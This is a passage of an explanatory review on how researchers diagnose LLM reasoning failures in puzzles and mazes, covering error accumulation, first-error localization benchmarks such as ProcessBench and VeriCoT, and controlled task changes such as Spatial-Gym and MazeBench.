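When errors accumulate, accuracy is nearly perfect on short tasks and then falls steeply as tasks get longer, which can look like a sudden loss of ability. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula for this on Tower of Hanoi by giving models an explicit rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the curve matched their formula. They take this as evidence of accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The match supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they measured the models' accuracy and not the errors in attention.

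Engineers can work around these failures, whatever their cause. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake. The system used a separate model call for each small step and settled disagreements by vote. This does not show that a single model could write the whole solution in one response.

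### When every failure is a loop

Some failed attempts contain no illegal move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns at Tower of Hanoi. In most trials, the pair made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. Such an attempt could go on forever, so researchers have to decide when to stop it, and their stopping rule can determine how they describe the failure.

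*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight models on mazes from 5×5 to 15×15 cells, with five mazes of each size. The models moved one step at a time. Before each move, they received their position, the goal, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and a full history of visited cells. A run ended in failure if the model visited one cell ten times or reached the limit of 3n² moves in an n×n maze. Walking into a wall did not end the run.

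Every failure was due to the ten-visit limit rather than the budget. Einarsson concluded that the models could not keep track of where they had been and lacked an effective spatial memory. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which solved every maze in the main test and one 30×30 maze but failed at 40×40.

The rules make the uniform result less surprising. With no failures for illegal moves, a model could fail only by reaching the visit limit or using up its move budget, and the visit limit was much easier to reach. In a 9×9 maze, the budget is 243 moves, and a model could use them all only by spreading them over at least 25 of the 81 cells. Any model that wandered around a smaller area for long enough would fail by looping, whatever had led it there.

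The models did loop. A cell has at most four neighbors, so a systematic search of these mazes would enter it at most four times, well short of ten. But the label does not show that poor memory caused the loops. A model that always steps toward the goal could keep entering the same dead end even if it remembered every earlier visit. A model might also misread the history or fail to use it when choosing a move. Einarsson found that several models solved only smaller mazes when the instructions were in Icelandic. Claude Sonnet 4's largest solved maze shrank from 12×12 to 8×8. The mazes were identical, so language affected performance, but the failures still had the same label.

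A wider set of labels can distinguish between failures that MazeEval's rules group together. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) sorts the failures of small models into illegal moves, unreadable output, loops and stopping too soon. For a version of GPT-2 trained on Blocks World, loops made up 80.7% of failures on puzzles similar to its training data, while illegal moves made up 91.4% of failures on less familiar puzzles.

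### What an illegal move leaves unexplained

If the rules are coded correctly and the program has extracted the right list of moves, a simulator can determine whether a move is legal. Unlike the labeling of SPaRC's traces, this check doesn't require two readers to agree on a category. But the same illegal move can have several causes. In the three-disk example, the model may have ignored the size rule, tracked disk 1's position incorrectly, or written "peg 2" in place of another peg.

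Researchers can locate the error more precisely by asking the model to write the state after each move as well as the move itself. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example in which a model sorts a list of numbers by swapping neighbors, with positions counted from 0. From [1, 3, 4, 2, 5], the model swaps positions 1 and 2, which should give [1, 4, 3, 2, 5]. It writes [1, 4, 2, 3, 5] instead and continues from there. Every swap is legal in this puzzle, so a simulator that checked only the moves would find no error until the final list turned out to be unsorted. Comparing each list the model writes with the correct one reveals the mistake at the step where it occurs.

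*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used this method on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. It gave the models the best strategy and asked for both the move and the resulting position, to separate a bad choice of move from a mistake in carrying it out. It also tested each step many times from the correct position. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was never above 8% at any step. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but at a few the model was wrong more than half the time.

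GPT-5.2 also had such hard steps on larger boards, and these steps differed considerably between models. A majority vote over repeated attempts didn't solve the problem, because the model kept making the same mistake. An occasional slip and a hard step can look identical in a single trace, since the simulator reports one illegal move either way. Telling them apart requires running the model again from the same position.

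## How is the first wrong step found in a chain of deductions?

A simulator can check a move in Tower of Hanoi because the rules define every legal move, but no rules define every valid step in a deduction written in ordinary language. A step may depend on a premise the model never states, and steps have no fixed boundaries. A false step can also look reasonable until its consequences appear.

A small logic-grid puzzle shows these problems. Ana, Ben and Cara live in a row of three houses, numbered from left to right. One has a cat, one a dog and one a fish. There are four clues:

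1. Ana lives in house 1.
2. Ben lives to the right of Ana.
3. Cara has the cat.
4. The dog lives directly to the right of the cat.

Suppose that a model writes this trace:

| Step | Text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana is in house 1. | Given by clue 1 |
| 2 | Ben is to the right of Ana, so he is in house 2. | Unjustified: he could be in house 3 |
| 3 | That leaves house 3 for Cara. | Follows from step 2 |
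| 4 | Cara has the cat, so the cat is in house 3. | Follows from step 3 and clue 3 |
| 5 | The dog is directly to the right of the cat, so it is in house 4. | There is no house 4 |

In the solution, Ana has the fish in house 1, Cara has the cat in house 2 and Ben has the dog in house 3. The first error is step 2, which relies on the unstated premise that Ben lives next door to Ana. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2. A hurried reader might notice only the house that doesn't exist and conclude that the model miscounted the houses. The distance between the error and the contradiction depends on how the reader divides the trace. If the model had put steps 2 to 4 in one sentence, the contradiction would come in the next step.

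### Human labels

The most direct method is to ask people to mark the first error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. Twelve open-weight models wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled them. A step counted as wrong if it had a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification.

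The experts did not label anything after the first error. They also did not label types of error, which Zheng and colleagues considered impractical.

The models had divided their solutions unevenly, some into fragments and others into long paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new breaks before the experts began. It also altered the content of under 0.5% of solutions, and they removed any solution whose final answer changed.

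Three experts labeled each solution, with up to two more joining until three agreed. The experts could consult a reference solution, but about 30% of the solutions were still discarded. Among the remaining solutions in the hardest, Olympiad-level set, the first three experts all agreed on 80.1% of the correct ones but only 47.8% of those with an error. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to locate. Its solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps.

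Researchers who label every step need a rule for steps that depend on an earlier error. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) labeled 8,509 steps taken by AI agents that use tools such as web search. Once an agent made an error, the researchers also marked every step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to an unrelated subtask. Under this rule, the trace about the three houses has four wrong steps, while ProcessBench would record only step 2. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

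### Model judges

Researchers also use model judges to find first errors. Some are general models prompted to review a solution. Others are process reward models, trained specifically to grade steps. The one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) estimates after each step the probability that the reasoning so far is valid. Its predicted first error is the first step where this estimate falls below 0.5.

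The standard score for these judges combines two accuracies. One is the share of correct solutions that the judge passes as correct. The other is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies exactly the right step. The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on correct solutions × accuracy on flawed solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

With accuracies of 80% and 50%, the F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 62%, while the ordinary average is 65%. A judge that passes everything would have an ordinary average of 50%, but its F1 would be zero because it never finds an error.

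In the benchmark's original 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9%, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o and 56.5% for the best process reward model. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a grader trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations had a very low F1 score.

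Model judges can do worse on other material. Fan and colleagues showed their annotators suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The annotators' final labels matched each model's suggestions only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. This task is harder than finding the first error in mathematics because every step must be labeled, and there is a third label for steps that neither help nor harm. Even a perfect match with the human labels would not show which step changed the answer.

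### Translating steps into logic

A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, can check deductions without a judge's opinion. But something first has to turn the sentences into formulas, and in Feng, Weir and colleagues' *VeriCoT* (2025) a language model does this. For each step, the system works as follows:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula.
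2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts the statements established so far. If so, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the formula follows from those statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither follows nor conflicts, the language model looks for extra premises in the question, in any source document or in common sense. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.

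A step that the model cannot put into the supported kind of logic is *untranslatable*.

In the puzzle, step 2 should be marked ungrounded, because no clue places Ben next door to Ana. But the language model could repeat the trace's mistake and add "Ben lives directly to the right of Ana" as a premise. The solver would then accept step 2. Feng and colleagues can ask a model judge to review the added premises, but this brings back some of the uncertainty the solver was meant to remove.

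They tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

| Questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sets of facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Traces that pass the check are more likely to have correct answers, especially when the questions are already close to formal logic. But in tax law, about five out of six traces with correct answers fail. Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure, which Feng and colleagues attribute to models making unsupported assumptions. Some of those steps may have been sound but failed because the system didn't find the right premise. The table also doesn't show how often the system finds the first error, because it compares the results with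 final answers rather than labeled steps.

#### What is lost in translation

An example from Feng and colleagues shows how a translation can lose part of a sentence's meaning. A child called Charlie was born in 2005, and a step in the trace is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". To support this step, the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had wrongly given the limit as 15, this premise would contradict it.

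With the given formula, the solver would find the false step ungrounded rather than contradictory. The premise only requires Charlie to be 18 or younger, so an age of ten would satisfy both the premise and the false step. A human reader knows that someone born in 2005 must be 17 or 18 in 2023, but the solver has no lower limit unless the translation includes one.

Translation can also fail because of a mismatched name. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a puzzle's clues in a formal language for a solver. The puzzles came from *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Of 248 failures in one run, 65% happened because the model used a name that did not match the puzzle's declared list. In another 24%, the output was cut off before the model had written all the constraints, and in 9% the constraints contradicted each other. Most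 of these failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model could make the deductions.

Tests of formal checking may also leave out material that is hard to translate. *SymStep* (2026) reports high accuracy for a symbolic checker on ZebraLogic, but it covers only 35 puzzles and excludes any that had more than one solution or clues the program could not read.

#### False, unjustified and unhelpful steps

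A program that has all the clues in formal language from the start can catch a wrong step before a contradiction surfaces. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a solver this way to train small models on logic puzzles. The models wrote each step in both prose and formal language, and the solver checked each step against the whole puzzle. It would reject step 2 of the houses trace immediately, because the four clues together rule out Ben living in house 2.

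The same method can miss a lucky guess, because a solver can show that a step is true without showing that the trace gave a good reason for it. Suppose step 2 said "Ben is to the right of Ana, so he is in house 3". That is no better justified than house 2, but the clues taken together imply it. Ali and colleagues call a step valid if the clues and the puzzle's basic rules imply it, so this one would pass. In a puzzle with only one solution, any correct guess about that solution is valid in this sense.

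A step can also be valid but of little use. Ali and colleagues had to separate valid steps from "novel" ones because a model can fill a trace with true statements that it has already established. A novel step must be valid, add something to the earlier steps and not simply restate a clue. Under this strict definition, once a trace has placed Ana in house 1 and Ben in house 3, concluding that Cara is in house 2 does not count as novel, since the earlier steps and the rule of one person per house already imply it.

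*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a related problem in traces for ZebraLogic puzzles. At some steps, models drew only one conclusion when several were possible. A search for the first false step would not flag these steps, even if a missing conclusion would have solved the puzzle.

### Finding the origin instead of the symptom

Many traces cannot be translated completely, so judges have to work with the prose. A judge that reads forward and stops at the first step that looks wrong may stop too late. In the trace about the houses, a judge that read clue 2 carelessly would accept steps 2, 3 and 4 and report step 5 as the first error.

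The PRO method, from *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries to find the first wrong step by asking a language model whether each step follows from the ones before it and whether it can support the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model examines that part of the trace in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five places where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewritten step fits with the steps around it before choosing the most likely origin.

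The last stage matters most in a case like the housing puzzle. Step 3 follows from step 2, so comparing neighboring steps would not expose the mistake there. The comparison would reveal a problem only around steps 4 and 5, and the method would then have to trace it back.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with Graph of Verification, a method that only checks forward. They used 400 grade-school problems from ProcessBench and 450 medical traces, half of which contained an inserted error. The table shows F1 scores calculated from their reported accuracies.

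| Model used as judge | Grade-school math: forward only | Grade-school math: PRO | Medicine: forward only | Medicine: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.3% | 79.1% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1% | 83.2% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8% | 87.4% | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 80.1% | 21.8% | 41.3% |

The differences in mathematics were negligible. With DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, PRO found two more first errors out of 207. The gains in medicine were larger, but all four models also raised more false alarms. With Qwen2.5 32B, the share of correct traces that passed fell from 81.8% to 71.1%. PRO never located more than about 42% of the medical errors.

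Better evidence that PRO helps with delayed symptoms comes from an arithmetic task in which Wang and colleagues varied the length of the chain. At the shortest length, PRO scored about one point less than the forward method. Its relative performance improved with each increase in length, and at the longest it scored 56.5% against the forward method's 46.6%. They ran this test with only one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

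It can be debatable which error is the origin. In Wang and colleagues' main medical example, about a boy with type 1 diabetes, the inserted error is an early, unsupported claim about the cause in step 2. The forward method instead reports step 5, which refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. Wang and colleagues treat step 5 as a consequence of step 2. But it is hard to see how committing too early to a cause would lead a model to confuse insulin with a diuretic, so step 5 may be a second, independent error. Step 2 would still come first, but correcting it would not necessarily fix step 5.

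#### Can models locate their own first errors?

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, asked models to find the first error in their own solutions. They tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions covering mathematics, science and common sense, but not logic puzzles. The models wrote their reasoning one step at a time, and the test used only solutions with wrong answers.

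In one version, the model saw its solution as a list of numbered steps and gave the number of the first one it judged wrong. In the other, it saw the same text without numbering and quoted the passage it judged wrong. A program cut the solution just before the reported error. If the text before the cut contained no errors, it counted as a "clean prefix". Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of attempts produced a clean prefix with numbered steps, and 17% to 67% did without them. Since the text was the same, marking the boundaries seems to have made the error easier to locate, or at least easier to report.

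A clean prefix is a lenient measure of success because a model can get one by choosing a step that is too early, and would always get one by choosing step 1. Samanta and colleagues respond by showing that the larger models' choices cluster around the reference position. That reference came from three Claude models rather than people. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases, and when no two agreed, the researchers used the middle position.

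When models continued from an error-free prefix, they reached a correct answer 2.7 times as often as when the prefix still contained an error. The leftover error may well have misled them, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because problems on which a model can find its mistake may also be easier for it to solve. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the same group applied this error-finding ability to training. Models that restarted from their own estimate of the first error improved more than those that restarted from a random step.

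Outside such a test, a model also has to detect that its answer is wrong before it looks for the error. The models in Samanta and colleagues' study flagged 75.7% of wrong answers, but also about a quarter of correct ones. They corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the initially correct ones to wrong answers.

### Which errors appear in logic puzzles?

Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, counted errors by step in models' solutions to logic-grid puzzles. They gave 274 puzzles to five models available in April 2024, before the first reasoning models. To develop their error categories, they read traces in batches of 30 until they stopped finding new types of error, after 150 traces. They then had GPT-4o classify every sentence in all 1,370 traces by whether its premise and its conclusion were right, with a separate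 category for sentences that drew no conclusion.

Most sentences contained no error, although many only repeated clues or earlier findings. GPT-4 solved 14 puzzles, or 5.1%, even though more than 46% of its sentences drew a correct conclusion from a correct premise. Tyagi and colleagues explain that the correct deductions came mostly in the first half of the traces and the errors mostly in the second. An answer also had to match the solution in every cell of the table, so one mistake was enough to fail.

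In the most common errors, the model drew a wrong conclusion from a correct premise. Some of these were general faulty deductions, and in others the model failed to rule out every option it should have. Errors inherited from earlier steps were also common, but their number depends partly on how they are counted. In the trace about the houses, the model misread one clue, but steps 3, 4 and 5 would all count as having a wrong premise. If the model had stopped after step 2, those three steps would not have added to the total.

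The labels also need checking. Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 20 traces and found that they agreed on about 86% of steps. One of their published examples looks like a mistake by GPT-4o. A model concludes that "Zeno must be 69%, and UCLA must be 62%". GPT-4o marks this as wrong because clue 2 has already established that UCLA is 62%. But the model also put UCLA at 62%, so this is no reason to reject its conclusion.

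*PHANTOM RECALL*, by some of the same researchers, applied a similar scheme to altered versions of well-known puzzles. In traces from five open-weight models, about 46% to 51% of steps were logically sound and 17% to 19% only restated something. Roughly 25% to 35% drew a wrong conclusion, and fewer than 6% reached a correct one from a faulty premise. GPT-4o's labels matched human readers' labels only 71% of the time, so the differences between the models are too small to rank them by how soundly they reason.

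## Do controlled changes to the task confirm the diagnosis?

Running a model again from the same position shows whether an error recurs, but not why. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the task. If a trace suggests that an obstacle makes the model fail, removing the obstacle should help it succeed.

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 mazes and often confuses rows with columns in its traces. A researcher prints the coordinates in every cell and runs the same mazes again. If the model now solves 80, three quarters of its failures have disappeared, which supports the diagnosis. If it solves only 24, the confusion may have been harmless, or the model may have a second problem that still makes it fail.

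The change should also keep everything else the same, which is hard to do. Printed coordinates, for example, make the prompt longer and may lead the model to check its route more often, so some of the improvement could come from the extra checking.

### A clearer prompt for SPaRC

Kaesberg and colleagues tried to reduce illegal paths, such as those that cross a rule cell, by rewriting SPaRC's prompt to stress the path rules. They then gave o4-mini the same 500 puzzles.

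| | Original prompt | Prompt stressing path rules |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that cross a rule cell | 51.2% | 29.0% |
| Paths that cross or overlap themselves | 31.2% | 21.2% |
| Puzzles solved | 15.8% | 21.0% |

With the new prompt, o4-mini kept about 111 more paths off the rule cells but solved only about 26 more puzzles. At the hardest level it still solved only 1 of 89. The clearer instructions evidently prevented many illegal paths, so those were partly a problem of following the rules, but most of the puzzles remained unsolved for other reasons.

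Another of the paper's comparisons supports the same conclusion. Without the worked example included in the original prompt, o4-mini broke fewer path rules but solved only 12.6% of the puzzles.

These results test only the labels that a program gave to final paths, not what people found by reading traces, all of which came from R1 70B. Testing whether misread coordinates caused R1's failures would require a separate experiment on R1.

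### Allowing only legal moves

Spatial-Gym presents the same puzzles step by step and makes illegal paths impossible. On each turn, the model receives the board, its path so far and a list of legal moves, and chooses one of those moves. It can still fail by getting stuck or by reaching the end with a symbol's rule broken. Kaesberg and colleagues tested eight open-weight models.

If illegal paths had been the main obstacle, scores should have risen sharply. Weaker models gained between 2.3 and 5.4 percentage points, with Qwen 3 32B going from 5.2% to 10.6%. The two strongest models did worse, with GPT-OSS 120B falling from 21.6% to 16.0% and OLMo 3.1 32B from 16.2% to 11.4%.

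Two simple programs provide baselines for these scores. One made random legal moves, and the other took the shortest route to the end, ignoring every symbol except the gaps.

| Solver | Reached the end | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 31% | 2.4% |
| Shortest route | 100% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, allowed to undo moves | 94% | 10.2% |

GPT-OSS usually reached the end, but about four in five of its finished paths broke a symbol's rule. In many failed attempts, a program would therefore find an illegal path first, and fixing that fault often exposed another.

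The losses among stronger models are harder to explain because Spatial-Gym both removes illegal moves and makes the model commit to one move at a time. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that choosing single moves draws attention away from the whole route. They also mention that long transcripts may be hard to handle and that the models may have memorized solutions in the original format. A researcher could separate the effects of the two changes by asking for one move at a time without listing the legal ones.

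#### The option to undo a move

In about half of the hand-read SPaRC traces, R1 identified a mistake or dead end but still submitted a wrong path. Models may detect their errors too late to repair them. If so, Spatial-Gym's setting that lets models undo moves should help.

The change helped models reach the end of more puzzles, with R1 Distill 32B rising from 50% to 88%. But only weaker models solved more puzzles, gaining 1.1 to 2.7 points, while GPT-OSS lost another 5.8 points.

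According to Kaesberg and colleagues, this happened because the models mostly undid moves to shorten their routes and rarely to explore different ones. A shorter route reaches the end more reliably but may skip a detour that a symbol requires. Shortening routes would pull every model toward the shortest-route program's score of 6.4%, which would help models below that level and hurt those above it. The results fit this account, but eight models are limited evidence for it. GPT-OSS also seldom undid moves, so shorter routes may not explain its whole loss.

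### Replacing a picture with text

Mazes presented as pictures provide the clearest confirmation of a diagnosis. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 maze images with grids from 5×5 to 20×20 cells. To get credit, a model must correctly state whether the goal is reachable, the length of the shortest route and the moves along it.

In the published traces, Claude models turn the picture into a written grid, row by row, then try a route through it. When they run into a wall, they go back and try another. The grid is often wrong, even though the search looks reasonable. In three examples, Claude Opus 4.6 reports a 5×5 maze as 7×7, an 8×8 maze as 10×10 and a 9×9 maze as 11×11. In the 9×9 maze, it finds a 14-step route through cells that are actually walls, to a goal that cannot be reached.

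These traces suggest that the models misread the picture but could find a route if they had the correct grid. Rodríguez Salgado tested this by giving them the correct grid as text instead of the picture. The results below are for 100 mazes, with both models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Solved from picture | Solved from text grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 90% |

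(Rodríguez Salgado compares Sonnet's 80% with the 6% it scored on pictures without extra reasoning, but the 2% is the fairer comparison because the effort setting is the same.)

With a text grid, Opus 4.7's failures fell from 69 to 10, so most of its difficulty was in turning the picture into a usable grid. The text grid both corrected errors and spared the model from writing out a grid itself, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A researcher who saw only the wrong routes might have blamed the model's planning.

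Adding a picture can lower a model's accuracy even when the text is correct. In Spatial-Gym, Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it also received a picture of the board. The text was complete, so the picture must have interfered in some way.

#### Do the strongest models search in the same way?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the same 100 maze pictures with no reasoning, 92% at low reasoning effort and 96% at medium effort. Rodríguez Salgado argues that it also converts the picture to a grid and then lists routes one by one, which he calls brute force. The evidence for this is less direct because GPT-5.5's reasoning is hidden. Its score would be expected to rise with more reasoning if it had to write out a search, but other methods could benefit from more reasoning too.

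He also points to the ten 20×20 mazes, of which GPT-5.5 solved four, and attributes the failures to a search too long for the output limit. But the model hit that limit on only two of the six mazes it failed. On another, it wrongly reported that the goal was unreachable. On the other three, it gave the correct length but a path that the scoring program rejected. The program accepted at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so if these mazes have more than 50, some of the rejected paths could be correct.

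Another experiment used a prompt meant to prevent the search, with instructions to trace the route visually and not to write a grid or search step by step. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 of 20 with the usual one, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a grid anyway.

Sonnet's trace shows that the intervention did not take effect. Without the trace, a researcher might have concluded that Sonnet performs equally badly with and without a grid. GPT-5.4's reasoning is hidden, so its score of 17 out of 20 could come from a visual method or from the same search as before.

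### When the text format changes the result

Models differ in how easily they can use a correct text grid. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same mazes as adjacency lists and as character grids. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes from the lists and 34% from the grids. On 7×7 mazes, it solved 80% and 16%, respectively. Both formats are text, so poor vision cannot explain the gap.

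Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust internal model of space. That is plausible for Gemini, but GPT-5-mini scored about the same in both formats, 30% and 32%. All four models scored between 26% and 34% on the smallest mazes with the character grids, although their scores with the lists ranged from 30% to 86%. Because the grid scores are so much closer together, something in that format may be limiting all four models.

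Li and colleagues also tested whether models reuse what they have worked out. Each prompt contained four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. They report 96–99% "semantic coverage" in the traces, but say the models did not use that understanding consistently. The coverage figure does not necessarily mean that the traces mentioned nearly all the relevant facts about the maze.

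The measure is actually a similarity score for two pieces of reasoning, here the model's reasoning on the first question and on its repetition. A program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the two:

semantic coverage = (1 + cosine similarity) / 2

The cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so even unrelated texts can score 0.5. In the detailed results, the score ranges from 0.81 to 0.98, but it does not measure accuracy. Two passages that differ only in whether a point is four or six steps away would probably score very high, though at least one must be wrong.

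What the models wrote is more informative than the score. When asked the same question again, Gemini redid the whole search, while Claude Haiku 4.5 referred to its "previous analysis" and reused the distances. The general conclusion that models treat each question as new therefore does not fit Claude in this test. Repeating a calculation is also not an error, and Li and colleagues credit it with keeping Gemini's answers to repeated questions accurate.

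A second test used three different questions about distances between the corners and the center, where the answers to the first two could help with the last. Gemini and Claude did slightly better on the last question than on the first two, while GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat did worse. But the last question may be harder or easier than the others. Asking it alone in a fresh prompt would show whether the earlier answers helped.

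### Testing one skill at a time

Instead of removing an obstacle, researchers can test the parts of a task separately. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, divided maze navigation into three skills:

- Local passability: which neighboring cells are open.
- Junction choice: which branch leads to the goal, and which cells are dead ends.
- Overall direction: which way to head.

The experiment tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,050 generated mazes without loops, from 3×3 to 30×30 cells. All three are chat models that were prompted to reason step by step but not trained as reasoning models.

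When the models had to write a complete route, none solved more than 6% of the 10×10 mazes. Yet they could answer some separate questions about mazes of that size and larger. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have the individual skills but fail at "aggregation", which means combining those skills over a long route.

The scores on the separate questions make that conclusion less convincing.

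| Question | Accuracy across maze sizes | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which directions are open from this cell? | 32–56% | 25% |
| Is this cell a dead end? | 50–64% | 50% |
| Which way should you head from midway? | 42–67% | 25% |
| Which branch at this junction leads to the goal? | about 40–67% | 25% |

A model that scores 50% on a yes-or-no question has shown no skill at all. Even the better scores are too low for a long route, where a single wrong choice can be enough to fail. On 7×7 mazes the models chose the right branch 52% of the time in separate questions, and a route had about 4.5 junctions. If each choice were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be:

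0.52^4.5 ≈ 5%

The actual success rate was 10%. For 10×10 mazes, the same calculation gives 2%, which matches the actual rate. We don't need to assume any special difficulty with combining skills to explain these failures.

Jiang and colleagues make this calculation themselves and respond to it. At 7×7, the models chose correctly at 43% of the junctions on their own routes and 52% in separate questions. At 30×30, the figures were 12% and 40%. They take the growing gap as evidence that the same decision becomes harder during a long route.

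But the gap could arise even if the skill stayed the same. In a maze without loops, a model that takes a wrong branch can reach the goal only by turning back, and these models almost never did so successfully. Every junction farther along the wrong branch then counts as another error. Suppose that a model is right half the time while it is on the correct route, and always continues forward after a mistake. Its average accuracy over four junctions would be:

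(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) / 4 ≈ 23%

More junctions would lower the average further, as in the larger mazes.

For local passability, however, the models scored higher on their routes than on separate questions. In 10×10 mazes, about 73% of the moves on their routes neither hit a wall nor jumped to a distant cell, but when asked separately, the models identified all the open directions only 34% to 38% of the time. A legal move requires finding just one open direction, while the question asks for all of them. This difference is a reason to be careful about treating any of the separate questions as a measure of the skill used on a route.

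#### Where the routes first went wrong

Jiang and colleagues also labeled the first illegal or wrong move in 1,484 failed attempts. They attributed 59% of these errors to junction choice, 39% to local passability and 1% to overall direction.

The program discarded the reasoning and assigned these labels from the final list of coordinates, so, like SPaRC's path labels, they don't identify the cause of an error. If a model turns east at a junction because it got the goal's location wrong, the program records an error in junction choice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong heading builds up slowly, so another error will usually come first. The 1% is therefore weak evidence that the models identified the correct direction.

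#### Handing part of the task to a program

In the study's strongest experiment, a program handled the easy parts by walking along corridors, returning from dead ends, and telling the model when it had reached a junction and had to choose. GPT-4o's success rate on 7×7 mazes rose from 2% to 94%. In a version with a generic prompt and no automatic return from dead ends, it solved only 8%.

This large effect fits the finding that the models rarely recovered from a dead end by themselves, but it does not show that GPT-4o chose branches well. With automatic returns and a record of failed branches, a solver can choose badly several times and still reach the goal. GPT-4o made about 16 junction decisions per maze, far more than the four or five on a typical correct route. Running the same program with random choices would show how much GPT-4o contributed.

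Jiang and colleagues point out that the two versions differed in both the wording of the prompt and the automatic returns, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The improvement also had limits, as success fell to near zero on 30×30 mazes, though they tested fewer of those.

### How current models do on grid tasks

GPT-4o could hardly solve a 7×7 maze, but newer models do much better. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 93% of path-planning problems when some cells of the map were unknown, and 100% at all three levels of difficulty when the whole map was visible. These tests were easier than MazeBench in that they accepted any legal route, not just a shortest one.

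Progress has been even faster on a harder kind of grid task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of unfamiliar turn-based games on grids. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

In the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1% on this test, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize read 160 replays with their reasoning traces and described three common failures. In one, the model recognized the effect of a single action but built a false theory of the game around it.

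By November 2026, ARC Prize listed these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 100% | November 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | November 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | November 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.05% | September 21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.81% | October 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% | October 7 |

The failures that ARC Prize described in the spring therefore no longer limit the strongest models, though many smaller models still score very low.

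#### How much of the failure came from the test?

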